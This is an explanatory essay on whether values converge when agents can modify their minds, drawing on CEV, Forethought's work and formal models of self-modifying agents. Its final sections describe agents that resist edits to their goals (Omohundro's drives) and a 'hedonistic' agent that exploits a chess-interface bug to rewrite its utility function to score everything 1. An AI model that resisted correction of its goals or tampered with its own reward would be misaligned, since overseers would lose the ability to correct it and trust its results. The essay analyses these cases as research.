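# How groups with diverse values behave when they can modify or enhance their own minds

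## The question and how to tell convergence from divergence

How groups with diverse values would behave if they could modify or enhance their own minds is an open question in the study of the long-term future. It draws on moral philosophy, social psychology, economics and research on artificial intelligence. People have always disagreed about what is worth wanting, but their brains have been much alike, and they have had only a few ways to alter them, such as upbringing, schooling, argument, habit and drugs. If people or other agents gained far stronger ways to change their own minds, the values of different groups could move closer together or further apart. Each individual's values could also become more or less extreme. These are separate questions, since two groups can converge on an extreme position as easily as on a mild one.

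The question arose in debates about friendly AI, meaning AI with goals that are good for people. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI would do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought better. By about 2011, *So You Want to Save the World*, a list of open problems in the field, asked whether values converge under such extrapolation. Around 2015, related questions entered research agendas about worlds with many powerful agents. *List of multipolar research projects*, which the research group AI Impacts compiled from a January 2015 workshop, asks how far near-term values would last under competition. *Superintelligence 8*, a post in Katja Grace's online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, asks whether competing agents that modify themselves tend toward one stable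 form of general intelligence.

### The powers at issue

Enhancement means raising a mental capacity, such as memory, reasoning or empathy, above its usual level. Stimulant drugs keep people alert, and researchers have tried to improve memory and mood by passing small electric currents through the scalp, but no available method yet produces a large and lasting gain in intelligence or kindness.

A brain emulation would be a running computer copy of a particular brain, and no one has made one of a human being. If someone did, its owner could in principle duplicate it, speed it up or edit it, as people do with other software. *Superintelligence 27*, a later post from the same reading group, suggests that an emulation might not even start out with the values of the person it copies, because preserving those values might take a more faithful copy than useful work would. It adds that people have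 less idea how modified emulations would behave than unmodified ones.

Direct editing of values would change what a mind wants without using argument or experience. No precise method exists for humans, though drugs and brain injuries alter motives crudely. With AI systems, by contrast, developers already copy a trained model as often as they like and retrain it toward different aims. Self-modification is the general term for an agent deliberately altering its own mind, including its values.

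These powers could arrive unevenly, and people could use them differently. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a future in which some people stay basically human, some enhance their biological bodies and brains, and others upload themselves and then take any of a vast number of forms. They might also rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities. People who began with similar values could then diverge far more than anyone can now, though whether they would depends on what they want to begin with.

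### What counts as a value, and as a change in one

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it wants as a means to something else. Money is instrumental for nearly everyone. Health is a less obvious example. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure, and preference theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. As Forethought points out, both normally count physical health as good for a person, but neither counts it as good in itself. Much present moral agreement, including agreement about health, wealth and autonomy, may be about instrumental values.

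Convergence here means a fall over time in the distance between the values of different groups or individuals, and divergence means a rise in that distance. Writers on AI also use "convergence" to mean that agents with different values share instrumental goals. *So You Want to Save the World* reports a claim by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro that rational systems share the goals of protecting themselves, acquiring resources, replicating, preserving their goals, and becoming more efficient and more capable. If Omohundro is right, agents with wholly different terminal values would still compete for the same electricity, without their values becoming any more alike. Terminal values are therefore the relevant ones for judging convergence, because shared instrumental goals can mask disagreement about what the goals are for.

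People seek, or would welcome, some changes in their values. Reflection is the revision of one's values through learning, reasoning and imagination, and many people hope to do more of it. Value drift is a change that an agent's earlier self neither chose nor would endorse. For example, a student takes up law to defend the poor, and after twenty years mostly wants to win cases. If the student would have been dismayed by this change, it is drift. This definition is hard to apply because we can only question the later self, who tends to approve of how things turned out. Forethought argues that whole societies have the same problem, because people get their values largely from those that prevail around them and so will naturally see the path to those values as progress. Two groups can also converge through drift, ending up with the same values even though the original members of both would have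 regretted it.

### Measuring distance, spread and extremity

The table scores one value on a scale from 0 to 10, such as the weight a person gives to strangers' interests relative to their own family's. It shows a starting position for two hypothetical groups of three people each, and three ways that position might change. Extremity is the distance from the scale's midpoint, 5.

| | Group A | Group B | Distance between group averages | Range within each group | Average distance from 5 |
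|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Groups scatter | 0, 4, 8 | 2, 6, 10 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Groups close ranks | 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Everyone moves to one end | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

When the groups scatter, the distance between their averages halves while the range inside each group quadruples. This is convergence if one compares the averages, but not if one compares individuals. The expected gap between two people drawn at random, one from each group, rises from 4 points to about 4.2. When the groups close ranks, disagreement inside each group vanishes and the averages move further apart.

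Extremity rises by the same amount in both cases, from 2 to 3, although the group averages moved in opposite directions. So we can't tell from extremity alone whether groups have converged. *Deliberative Distortions*, a paper on discussion groups, makes a related distinction between homogenization, in which participants converge on the same attitude, and polarization, in which they adopt more extreme attitudes. In everyday speech, "polarization" usually means two camps moving apart. That is divergence between groups, and it may happen with or without homogenization or more extreme attitudes.

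Extremity, in this first sense, is how far an individual's values lie from a stated reference point, so it depends on which point is chosen. The last row of the table is the most extreme when measured from 5, but not extreme at all when measured from 9, perhaps because the surrounding society sits there. Extremity can also mean how completely one value outweighs the others, which no single scale can show. Suppose a person divides 100 points among family, fairness and knowledge. A change from 40, 30 and 30 to 90, 5 and 5 makes that person's values much more lopsided. If a second person starts with the same values and makes the same change, the two remain as close as before, but they move far apart if the second person puts the 90 points on knowledge instead.

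### The same values with more power

People reveal their values partly by what they do, which depends on what they can afford. Imagine two groups with equal budgets. Each first buys a good that both want, which costs 10 units, and spends the rest on a good that only it wants. If each has 10 units, their spending overlaps completely, and an observer would conclude that they have the same values. Raising each budget to 100 units reduces the overlap to a tenth, even though neither group's values have changed. The overlap is 10/B for any budget B of at least 10, so it keeps shrinking as the budgets grow.

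The same arithmetic can hide a real convergence. Suppose that, as the budgets grow to 100, the first group comes to care about the second group's private good and spends half of its spare 90 units on it. The overlap in spending is now 55 per cent (the 10 shared units plus 45), down from 100 per cent, even though the groups' values have moved closer. One way to separate the effects of power and values is to hold power fixed and ask what each group would now buy with the old budget of 10, and what each would have bought with 100 before any values changed.

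Forethought argues that people with two different moral views may agree for a long way down their lists of priorities for improving the world, starting with cures for easily curable diseases and, soon after, the end of extreme poverty, but eventually run out of shared items. In the essay's example, a hedonist and a preference theorist would at present make much the same improvements to a life. With enough power, though, the hedonist's ideal life might approach an undifferentiated bliss with few preferences left in it, which the preference theorist could regard as getting worse. This goes further than the budget example, in which the groups merely buy different things, because pursuing one ideal can rule out the other when there is only one future to shape.

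The strength of this point depends on the example's assumption that people can get enough of the goods both groups want. If both groups put half of any budget into a shared good, the overlap would stay at half however rich they became. The assumption seems fair for cures for known diseases. It is less obvious for safety or knowledge, which could absorb almost any budget. Forethought supports the general claim by argument rather than measurement.

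### Four causes of convergence

Values that have converged may later diverge, depending largely on why they converged. Better reasoning, imitation, outside pressure and selection can each produce the same fall in the measured distance between values.

More knowledge and clearer thinking would remove disagreements that rest on mistakes, and enhancement might speed this up. Some of these mistakes are factual. In Forethought's example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. Other people reason badly from principles they share, and would admit the error once someone pointed it out. But the two people in the euthanasia case never differed in their terminal values, so only their views about the means converge. Reasoning brings terminal values together only if it changes what someone wants for its own sake, and philosophers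 dispute how far it can do that.

Imitation can bring people's values together without giving anyone new reasons. If one person sits at 2 on the scale and another at 8, and each moves a quarter of the way toward the other, they reach 3.5 and 6.5. Each repetition halves the gap again. Mäs, Flache and Kitts, in *Cultural Integration and Differentiation in Groups and Organizations*, note that formal models built on this kind of conformity predict uniformity in any connected network, yet diversity persists even in small groups, so something must counteract conformity. Meeussen, Schaafsma and Phalet (2014), in *When values (do not) converge*, followed the achievement and relational values of people in 33 real work groups. Members of culturally similar groups influenced each other's values toward consensus, while members of highly diverse groups did not, even though the study found no difference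 in initial value similarity. The sample was small and the members were all ordinary humans, but if imitation already weakens across cultural lines, it may also be unreliable between people who have redesigned their minds in different ways.

Outside pressure changes behaviour first and may change belief later. People who voice odd moral views risk disapproval and lost chances to trade, and groups that do so risk coercion. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US federal government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons today disapprove of the practice. New powers over the mind could weaken or strengthen the effect of such pressure. An agent that no longer needs its neighbours has less reason to conform, but a government able to edit values directly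 could change what people believe without waiting for a later generation to accept views forced on an earlier one.

Selection is change in a population because some members survive, multiply or are copied more than others. Suppose a population has 90 agents with one set of values and 10 with another, and only the 10 copy themselves, doubling in number every year. After five years there are 320 of them, or 78 per cent of the population, and after ten years there are 10,240, or 99 per cent. The population is then more uniform than at the start, when 90 per cent shared one set of values, even though no agent has changed its values. AI Impacts lists among the risks of a world with many AI powers that evolutionary dynamics might lead to an outcome nobody wanted at the start. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a more specific worry in an exploratory talk, that value systems centred on growth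 and power for their own sake, which he calls "locust-like", may outcompete those that include concern for consciousness, beauty or the prevention of suffering. The strength of this argument depends on how much competition there would be.

The causes of convergence are hard to separate in real cases. Liberal democratic values have spread widely over the last few hundred years, and Forethought gives several possible explanations. People may have grown wiser and better educated. Liberalism may have just happened to win, in which case a German victory in the Second World War would have led to more authoritarian values. Societies with liberal views may have done better economically, or globalisation may have rewarded countries for conforming. If growing wisdom was the cause, enhancement might continue the trend. If liberal values spread because they helped industrial economies grow, they could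 lose that advantage once human labour no longer has economic value.

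## Arguments about whether reflection would bring values together

If growing wisdom explains some of the moral agreement people have reached over history, people who reflected for longer and with better minds might agree on more. Nobody can test this yet. Much of the debate concerns CEV, because that proposal works only if reflection brings people's values at least somewhat closer together.

### What CEV would extrapolate

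*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky would say his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. CEV extends this idea to everyone alive and to much harder questions. An AI would model each person's mind and work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster (which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking better), were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition means that the model includes people's influence on one another and not just the views each would reach alone.

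The wish to be a different sort of person matters most for terminal values. In another example, Fred plans to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but in fact Fred hates him. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If the AI models Fred with less hatred, that version of him is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

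Yudkowsky uses three rough quantities to describe how such a calculation might go wrong. Spread is unpredictability. For example, the model may only be able to assign a 30 per cent chance to Fred wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. This distance is between a person and their own extrapolated self, whereas convergence is defined by the distance between people or groups. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained. At medium distance, he would first need long education and argument, and at long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

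The AI would act only where wishes cohere, meaning that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little muddle or spread, and no strong opposition counters them. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a clear, strong preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might offset a mild and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them destroying existing cheesecake. Where people's wishes depend on decisions they have not yet made, the AI would leave the options open. If the calculation proved too chaotic, the AI would stop safely and visibly instead of guessing.

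Yudkowsky meant all this as a starting procedure that extrapolated humanity could vote to replace. By the time he published, he had decided that the rules about coherence and influence might make later improvements too hard to agree on, so he no longer treated them as fixed parts of the procedure.

### How much agreement would be enough

Under CEV, the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so if those wishes conflicted everywhere, it would have nothing to do. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might want nothing in this sense. But the agreement required could be quite modest. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on a website of explanatory articles, gives an example in which nearly everyone would, on reflection, want not to be turned into paperclips by a badly designed AI, but would still disagree about pizza toppings.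 The AI should then prevent the disaster and leave the choice of toppings alone. In 2004, Yudkowsky guessed that people would want a limited set of emergency measures, and that their wishes would be more likely to converge when the need was more obvious.

In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill use a much higher standard, which is whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. They also assume, based on a companion essay, that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value humanity could achieve. If so, two groups could agree on 99 questions out of 100 and each still lose most of what it cares about because of the last one. Doubts about agreement at this level of detail therefore don't necessarily apply to agreement on emergency measures.

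Agreement also does not guarantee a result that everyone could live with. Yudkowsky considered a case in which 80 per cent of humanity came to share selfish wishes and the other 20 per cent kinder ones. The 80 per cent might exclude the rest, or force convergence by arranging for them to grow up selfish too. He called this a real possibility but declined to rule it out in the design, because he thought programmers who fixed the answer in advance would be taking over the world. As a safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

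Arbital later sketched a fallback in which the AI would extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors and let them accept or reject the outcome for everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the calculation without any part of a person's extrapolated will that would ignore other people's welfare if it had the power to. This might well produce more agreement, but it would do so by changing whose wishes count. A similar problem arises if programmers try several definitions of "want" until one gives a coherent answer. Yudkowsky allowed a few attempts, but Arbital warns that after a dozen, the definition that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

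### The case for convergence

People often disagree because some of them have the facts wrong, which is one reason to expect convergence. Yudkowsky and Forethought both accept this, though neither estimates how much disagreement it explains. Knowledge can also reveal disagreement. Suppose two people oppose a drug that makes its users permanently content, because both believe it damages the heart. They then learn that it is harmless. One now favours it because she thinks contentment is what makes a life good, while the other still objects because he thinks a life needs achievement. They now disagree about the drug even though their terminal values have not changed.

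Better reasoning might do more to bring values together. Forethought quotes Bostrom's suggestion that philosophy has moved slowly because the human brain is badly suited to it, so that even the best philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. AI systems might reason about ethics far better, and each person might run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points. This could help people catch many more of their own inconsistencies, but they could resolve an inconsistency by dropping any of the conflicting beliefs. For example, two people might both think that moral standing depends on intelligence, that human infants have full standing, and that pigs have very little. On learning that pigs are more intelligent than infants, one might extend her concern to pigs, while the other might decide that moral standing depends on being human. Each would then be more consistent,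 but their values would be further apart.

Yudkowsky also argues from what people wish they were like. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis have opposing wishes that cancel out, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. This works when hatreds are mutual and about equally strong, but if two large groups despise the same small one, their hatreds add up too. The argument therefore also depends on most people wishing they hated less. Yudkowsky thought such yearnings looked universal across cultures, but he called his intuition about this "worthless reasoning" and said he could be wrong.

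Growing wealth might also make people behave more altruistically. Forethought points out that self-interested wants usually become satisfied faster than altruistic ones. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) expresses this as a utility function, U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x is what people buy for themselves, y is what they buy for altruistic reasons, and f flattens out as x grows. If f(x) = 10 ln x, for example, one more unit spent on oneself is worth 10/x and one more unit spent on others is always worth 1, so the person spends 10 units on themselves and gives away the rest. The share they give away rises from half when they have 20 units to 99 per cent when they have 1,000.

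Here, as in the earlier example of shared budgets, people's values stay the same and only the budget changes. Two rich altruists may also fund opposing causes. And self-interest need not level off, since someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more galaxies than a rival has. How much billionaires give now is weak evidence against the hopeful view. Forethought estimates that they hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. MacAskill adds that they reinvest most of what they earn, so their giving may be 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend.

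### Reflection as a random walk

Forethought objects that people have so far done very little moral reflection. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after walking 10 metres in any direction, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. People's current agreement, much of it about instrumental goods, would then be little evidence of where further reflection would lead them, especially if they also altered their minds and relied on AI advisers with different training.

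MacAskill models each moral view as a point on a plane that moves by Brownian motion, a continuous series of tiny random steps. The views all start from the same point and move independently. If σ sets the size of the steps, the expected distance of one view from the start after time t is σ√(πt/2). The gap between two views has twice the variance, so its expected size is σ√(πt), larger by a factor of √2. Both distances grow with the square root of time, so four times as much reflection doubles them.

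Divergence is built into these assumptions. Views that start at the same point cannot move any closer together. Assuming that people's steps are independent means assuming that they do not respond alike to the same arguments. If their steps had a correlation of 0.9 instead of zero, the gap at any given time would be only about a third as large, though it would still grow. The most important assumption is that a step is equally likely to go in any direction, which people who think that reflection corrects mistakes would deny.

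Suppose reflection adds a pull to these random steps, moving each view toward a shared target at a speed of k times its distance from the target. The average squared gap between two views then settles at 2σ²/k, wherever they began. With σ = 1 and k = 0.5, this is 4, so groups that start 10 apart converge and groups that start together drift apart until the typical gap is about 2. Without the pull, groups that start 10 apart have a typical gap of about 14 after 25 units of time. If each group has its own target, the two groups end up roughly as far apart as their targets, however close they started.

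We can't use the random walk model to determine whether people would diverge, because that depends on whether reflection has a shared target, which the model leaves out. The model does support the more modest claim that agreement after a short walk is poor evidence of agreement after a long one, which is mainly what Forethought uses it for.

### Realism and anti-realism

Moral realism, as MacAskill uses the term, is the view that there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If it is true, there are the same facts for all careful reasoners to discover, and even aliens and AI systems might discover them. Forethought considers convergence more likely if realism is true, but doubts that people would act on what they learned. Internalists about moral judgement hold that anyone who believes stealing is wrong is thereby more averse to stealing. If they are right, people might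 avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests, much as some people avoid being lectured about charity. Externalists hold that a person could sincerely believe stealing is wrong and be no more averse to it, in which case everyone might learn the truth without changing how they act.

People might also refuse to let reflection change their values very much. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and Forethought expects many people would similarly ask AI advisers to work from fixed religious or political premises. Others might foresee what reflection would lead them to value and still choose not to adopt those values. For example, someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that, after a very long period of reflection, they could no longer justify putting their partner ahead of strangers, and buy the present anyway.

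If people could edit their own motives, someone who believed a moral truth without caring about it could make themselves care. This would close the gap that externalists see between moral belief and action. But they could just as easily remove a motive that had become inconvenient. Whether moral realism led to shared values would then depend heavily on what people wanted when they gained this ability.

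Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. Forethought concentrates on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on a person's own preferences, or on those of an idealised version of that person. Different people's values would then converge only if their idealised versions had the same preferences, and Forethought argues that too many questions remain open for that. For example, two classical utilitarians who both want the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering would still have to agree on what pleasure is, what sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences is best. MacAskill quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that the pleasures of satisfying a thirst, listening to music and solving an intellectual problem have no distinctive quality in common. There are also open questions about how to reflect, such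 as how much weight to give intuition relative to simplicity, and how far people are willing to move from their present views.

An anti-realist might reply that all minds are drawn to some experiences and repelled by others, which gives them something in common to aim for. MacAskill finds this interesting but insufficient, because people already value some feelings during intense exercise or sad films that are unpleasant in other contexts.

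The argument about open questions gives strong reason to doubt that people would agree exactly, but much weaker reason to expect them to move apart. Two utilitarians who dispute which pleasure is best are closer to each other than either is to someone who cares only about wilderness. If that dispute is all that remains of a much larger disagreement, they have converged a long way. Forethought would still count most of the value as lost from each utilitarian's point of view, because it thinks the great majority of experiences are less than half as good as the very best for the resources they use. Someone who believes many different kinds of life are about equally good has less reason to worry.

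Forethought also questions the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. It argues that shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same specific values. If humans did converge, it says, the likely reason would also apply to other minds, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view. Here too the conclusion depends on how exact the agreement must be. A common psychology might be enough for a shared dislike of cruelty, but people who can redesign their emotions could change that psychology.

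In a 2014 post, *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, the computer engineer Wei Dai set out a wider range of positions than realism and anti-realism. The table lists each one and what it would suggest about groups that reflected for a very long time.

| If this is true | Groups that reflect would probably |
|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and advanced civilisations tend to find and follow them | Converge almost completely |
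| There are such facts, but only part of each mind responds to them | Share some values and keep others of their own |
| There are no such facts, but there is a correct way to turn drives and intuitions into consistent preferences | Reach definite values that differ where their drives differ |
| There is no correct way either, but each person's reflection settles in one place | Reach definite values that depend on each person's psychology |
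| Even one person's reflection goes to different places, depending on accidents such as the order of arguments | Reach no definite values, and perhaps scatter |
| There are no facts even about what is rational | Have no agreed standard for judging the result |

Partial convergence is a stable outcome in this scheme. If only part of each mind responds to moral facts, people could reflect for a million years and still differ about the rest.

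### Whether one person's values would settle

Philosophers have long discussed a one-person version of this problem. According to "ideal adviser" theories, what is good for someone is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of them would want for them. Full information is hard to imagine, because the adviser has to know about all the alternative lives, while part of what it is like to lead a sheltered life is not knowing about them.

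The philosopher David Sobel raised several objections to these theories. In one, as a reader's comment on Arbital's page describes it, the adviser might recommend death, knowing that the original person would want to die after seeing how poor their life was compared with a perfect one. The comment suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the original person could acquire with enough time and resources. Such an adviser would see the person as badly informed rather than beyond hope. The restriction makes the advice safer but would also rule out the more radical kinds of enhancement.

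In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson start from Sobel's objections and consider the extrapolated volition of a single person. They distinguish a theory of what a person's good consists in from a practical method for finding out what to do, and they treat CEV as the latter. They suggest simulating many versions of the same person, starting from different times in their life and developing along different paths, and having these versions vote and trade with one another. The use of a vote implies that the versions might disagree, which matters for measuring convergence. If a woman's reflective values could vary depending on which books she read first, then a difference between her values and her neighbour's means little unless it is larger than the differences among her own possible futures.

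In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) uses the name "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of them would value. This view had been something like his best guess about ethics, but he finds three problems with it. It threatens to be circular, since people need values to choose which idealised self to listen to. It may be indeterminate, because reasonable ways of idealising a person can give different answers. It can also make people passive, waiting to discover what they would care about when they may simply have to decide. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2004, writing that people cannot ask their volitions for an answer if asking is the only method they know.

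Carlsmith concludes that, unless some strong empirical assumptions hold, an idealised self cannot have the privileged authority that some people hope for. People can choose how much weight to give the views of various hypothetical selves. If he is right, whether a group converges is partly up to its members, who might all adopt the same method of reflection or each choose their own.

The mathematician Olle Häggström has worried that even one person's values may not cohere. Arbital illustrates the problem with someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of scores could represent these preferences, because onions would have to score higher than themselves. According to Arbital, experiments in behavioural economics produce such circles by arranging three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. A helper could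 still offer all three toppings at once, work out which the person would enjoy most, or ask what they would want after learning about the circle. The choice of method hardly matters for pizza, but it could matter a great deal for a circle among freedom, equality and security. Two people who began with the same circle could break it in different places and end up with different preferences, without either making a mistake.

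### Trade and threats between groups that still disagree

Groups whose values remain different may still be able to get much of what they want by trading. Moral trade, the subject of a 2015 paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, is an exchange people make to improve the world as they see it. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. On a much larger scale, people with ordinary moral views might take the Milky Way, while a minority who want as much total wellbeing as possible take all the other galaxies humanity can reach. Sometimes both sides can use the same resources. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

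How much groups gain from compromise depends on what they disagree about, and those with the most similar values don't always gain the most. Two groups that both care most about worship, but worship different gods, have little to offer each other, and either could probably strike a better bargain with environmentalists. Reflection could therefore make compromise harder if it led people to agree on which questions matter most but not on the answers. Forethought is also pessimistic about bargains between groups whose wants grow without limit in proportion to their resources, particularly if each group has a very specific idea of how best to use those resources. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Arguments like those in the essay have raised his subjective estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

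People may find it easier to agree on a process of reflection before they know what they would conclude from it. Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can agree on an experimental method. MacAskill likewise suggests that people who do not yet know what they would prefer after reflection might accept a common process that they would reject later. They would still have to settle how much each person's wishes count. A commenter on Arbital's page argues that equal weight for everyone alive is only one of many options, since others might want to weight people by their present influence, or give some weight to the dead or to future generations. Equal weight would also sharply reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who may be in a position to stop the project.

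A larger danger is that some groups will make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he complies, Bob may consider the resulting world worse than one in which Alice had never existed. MacAskill considers a case where people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future has 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of its possible value. If bad things count 100 times as much, it has 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing.

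The rules for bargaining can create the same problem. In a parliamentary model proposed by Bostrom, negotiation starts from a lottery in which each participant has a chance of becoming dictator. In a 2023 note on Arbital's page, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with spotting the flaw. Suppose 1 per cent of people really want to create a hell for everyone else, and a hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven is good. Even if the other 99 per cent all want the same heaven, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to them. They would do better to give the 1 per cent all the resources in return for a promise to do no harm. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start negotiations from such a lottery. He added that anyone who could not reliably see this, possibly including himself, was not reliable enough to implement CEV.

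Forethought expects that advanced AI could make contracts unbreakable, which would help groups that do not trust each other to trade. The same technology could help extortionists, whose threats work only if their victims believe they will carry them out. People who have moral objections to making threats could lose most of what they own to people who do not, and Forethought is not sure that any legal system could prevent this on terms that everyone would accept. Self-modification might give victims a defence. MacAskill cites the researcher Tobias Baumann's idea of surrogate goals, in which an agent gives itself a new and fairly trivial goal in the hope that extortionists will threaten that instead of the things it already cared about. For instance, a potential victim might make himself dread the destruction of some worthless object. He would then have a new terminal value that he acquired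 because of the risk of extortion.

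## Models of one agent that can change its own values

Most agents with clear goals have a reason not to do what the extortion victim does. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any capable system would protect its utility function, the rule that scores how much it wants each outcome, because it judges every proposed change by its current goals. Suppose a robot wants only to play chess and can rewrite its own software. It has a strong reason to adopt a faster algorithm, which would help it in every later game, but also a strong reason to refuse an edit that would make it want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books but burns them after a random fault or a suggestion from an arsonist. He expects self-modifying agents to study themselves carefully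 and write out their goals explicitly before they change anything, since a small mistake would affect everything they did afterwards.

If everyone reasoned like the chess robot, people's terminal values would stop changing once they could edit them. Two people at 3 and 7 on a ten-point scale would stay there, however clever they became.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example if an agent wants its own stored utility function to have the value zero. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent might also give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals, so that they believe it would retaliate even at a loss. He thinks the first two are unlikely to matter much.

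Other agents can also give an agent reasons to change its values. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website, a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated one would rather lose some of its goals than be destroyed. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) describes a machine that wants only paperclips and is ordered to care about ecosystems instead. It works out that obeying would lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Omohundro calls such situations rare and artificial, but they might be common where many agents compete and can prove to one another how they have edited themselves. If a victor made all the losers adopt its goals, their values would converge without anyone having reflected on them.

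### Three ways of valuing the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) states Omohundro's argument mathematically. At each time step t, the agent in the model acts on the world and chooses the policy it will use next, πₜ₊₁. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of actions and observations. The agent can change its policy directly, or change it indirectly by changing its utility function from uₜ to uₜ₊₁. A utility function scores each history between 0 and 1. Later scores are discounted by a factor of γ per step, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ = 0.9. The model overstates what a real agent could do, because it lets the agent make any edit at any time.

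The paper defines three kinds of agent, which differ in how they calculate the value of an action. In the table, h is the history up to and including the present step, E is the expected value, and V(h, π) is the value of what follows if policy π makes the later choices.

| Agent | Value of an action | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[uₜ₊₁(h) + γV(h, π)] | Score each step by the utility function the agent will have by then |
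| Ignorant | E[uₜ(h) + γV(h, π)] | Score everything by the current utility function, and assume that edits will not affect later choices |
| Realistic | E[uₜ(h) + γV(h, πₜ₊₁)] | Score everything by the current utility function, and take into account that the edited agent will make the later choices |

In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug in it. By typing a certain command, the agent can replace its utility function with one that gives every history a score of 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 0.5 per step while it tries to win, but only 0.1 once it stops caring. Keeping its goal is worth 5 to each of the three agents. The hedonistic agent values the edit at 10, because its future self will be satisfied whatever happens, so it types the command. The ignorant agent values the edit at 5, because it expects to keep playing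 just as well, so it may or may not make the edit. The realistic agent foresees that it will play badly from the next step on, so it values the edit at only 1.4 (0.5 for the current step plus 0.9 for all later steps) and keeps its goal.

Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold generally. A hedonistic agent can always reach the highest possible value by making itself satisfied with everything, and in the worst case it would then care only about surviving to enjoy that satisfaction. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident. Self-modification is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function.

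The proof for realistic agents works one step at a time. Suppose the present version of the agent makes the best possible choices according to the original utility function, u₁, including the choice of which policy will act next. If a candidate policy would do worse than the original in some situation that might arise, switching to it has a lower expected value than keeping the original, so the present version will not switch. The next version must therefore also make the best choices according to u₁, and the same reasoning applies to every version after it. The agent may still swap its policy for another that is equally good. The proof assumes that the utility function neither rewards nor punishes edits for their own sake. Tětek and colleagues later found that the result holds with probability 1, not in every conceivable history as the original theorem claims.

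Whether a group's values converge depends on which kind of agent its members resemble. Realistic agents would keep their disagreements. Two hedonistic agents with opposed values could both edit themselves to be satisfied with everything. Their values would then converge completely, and neither would care about what it originally wanted. Ignorant agents could end up with any values.

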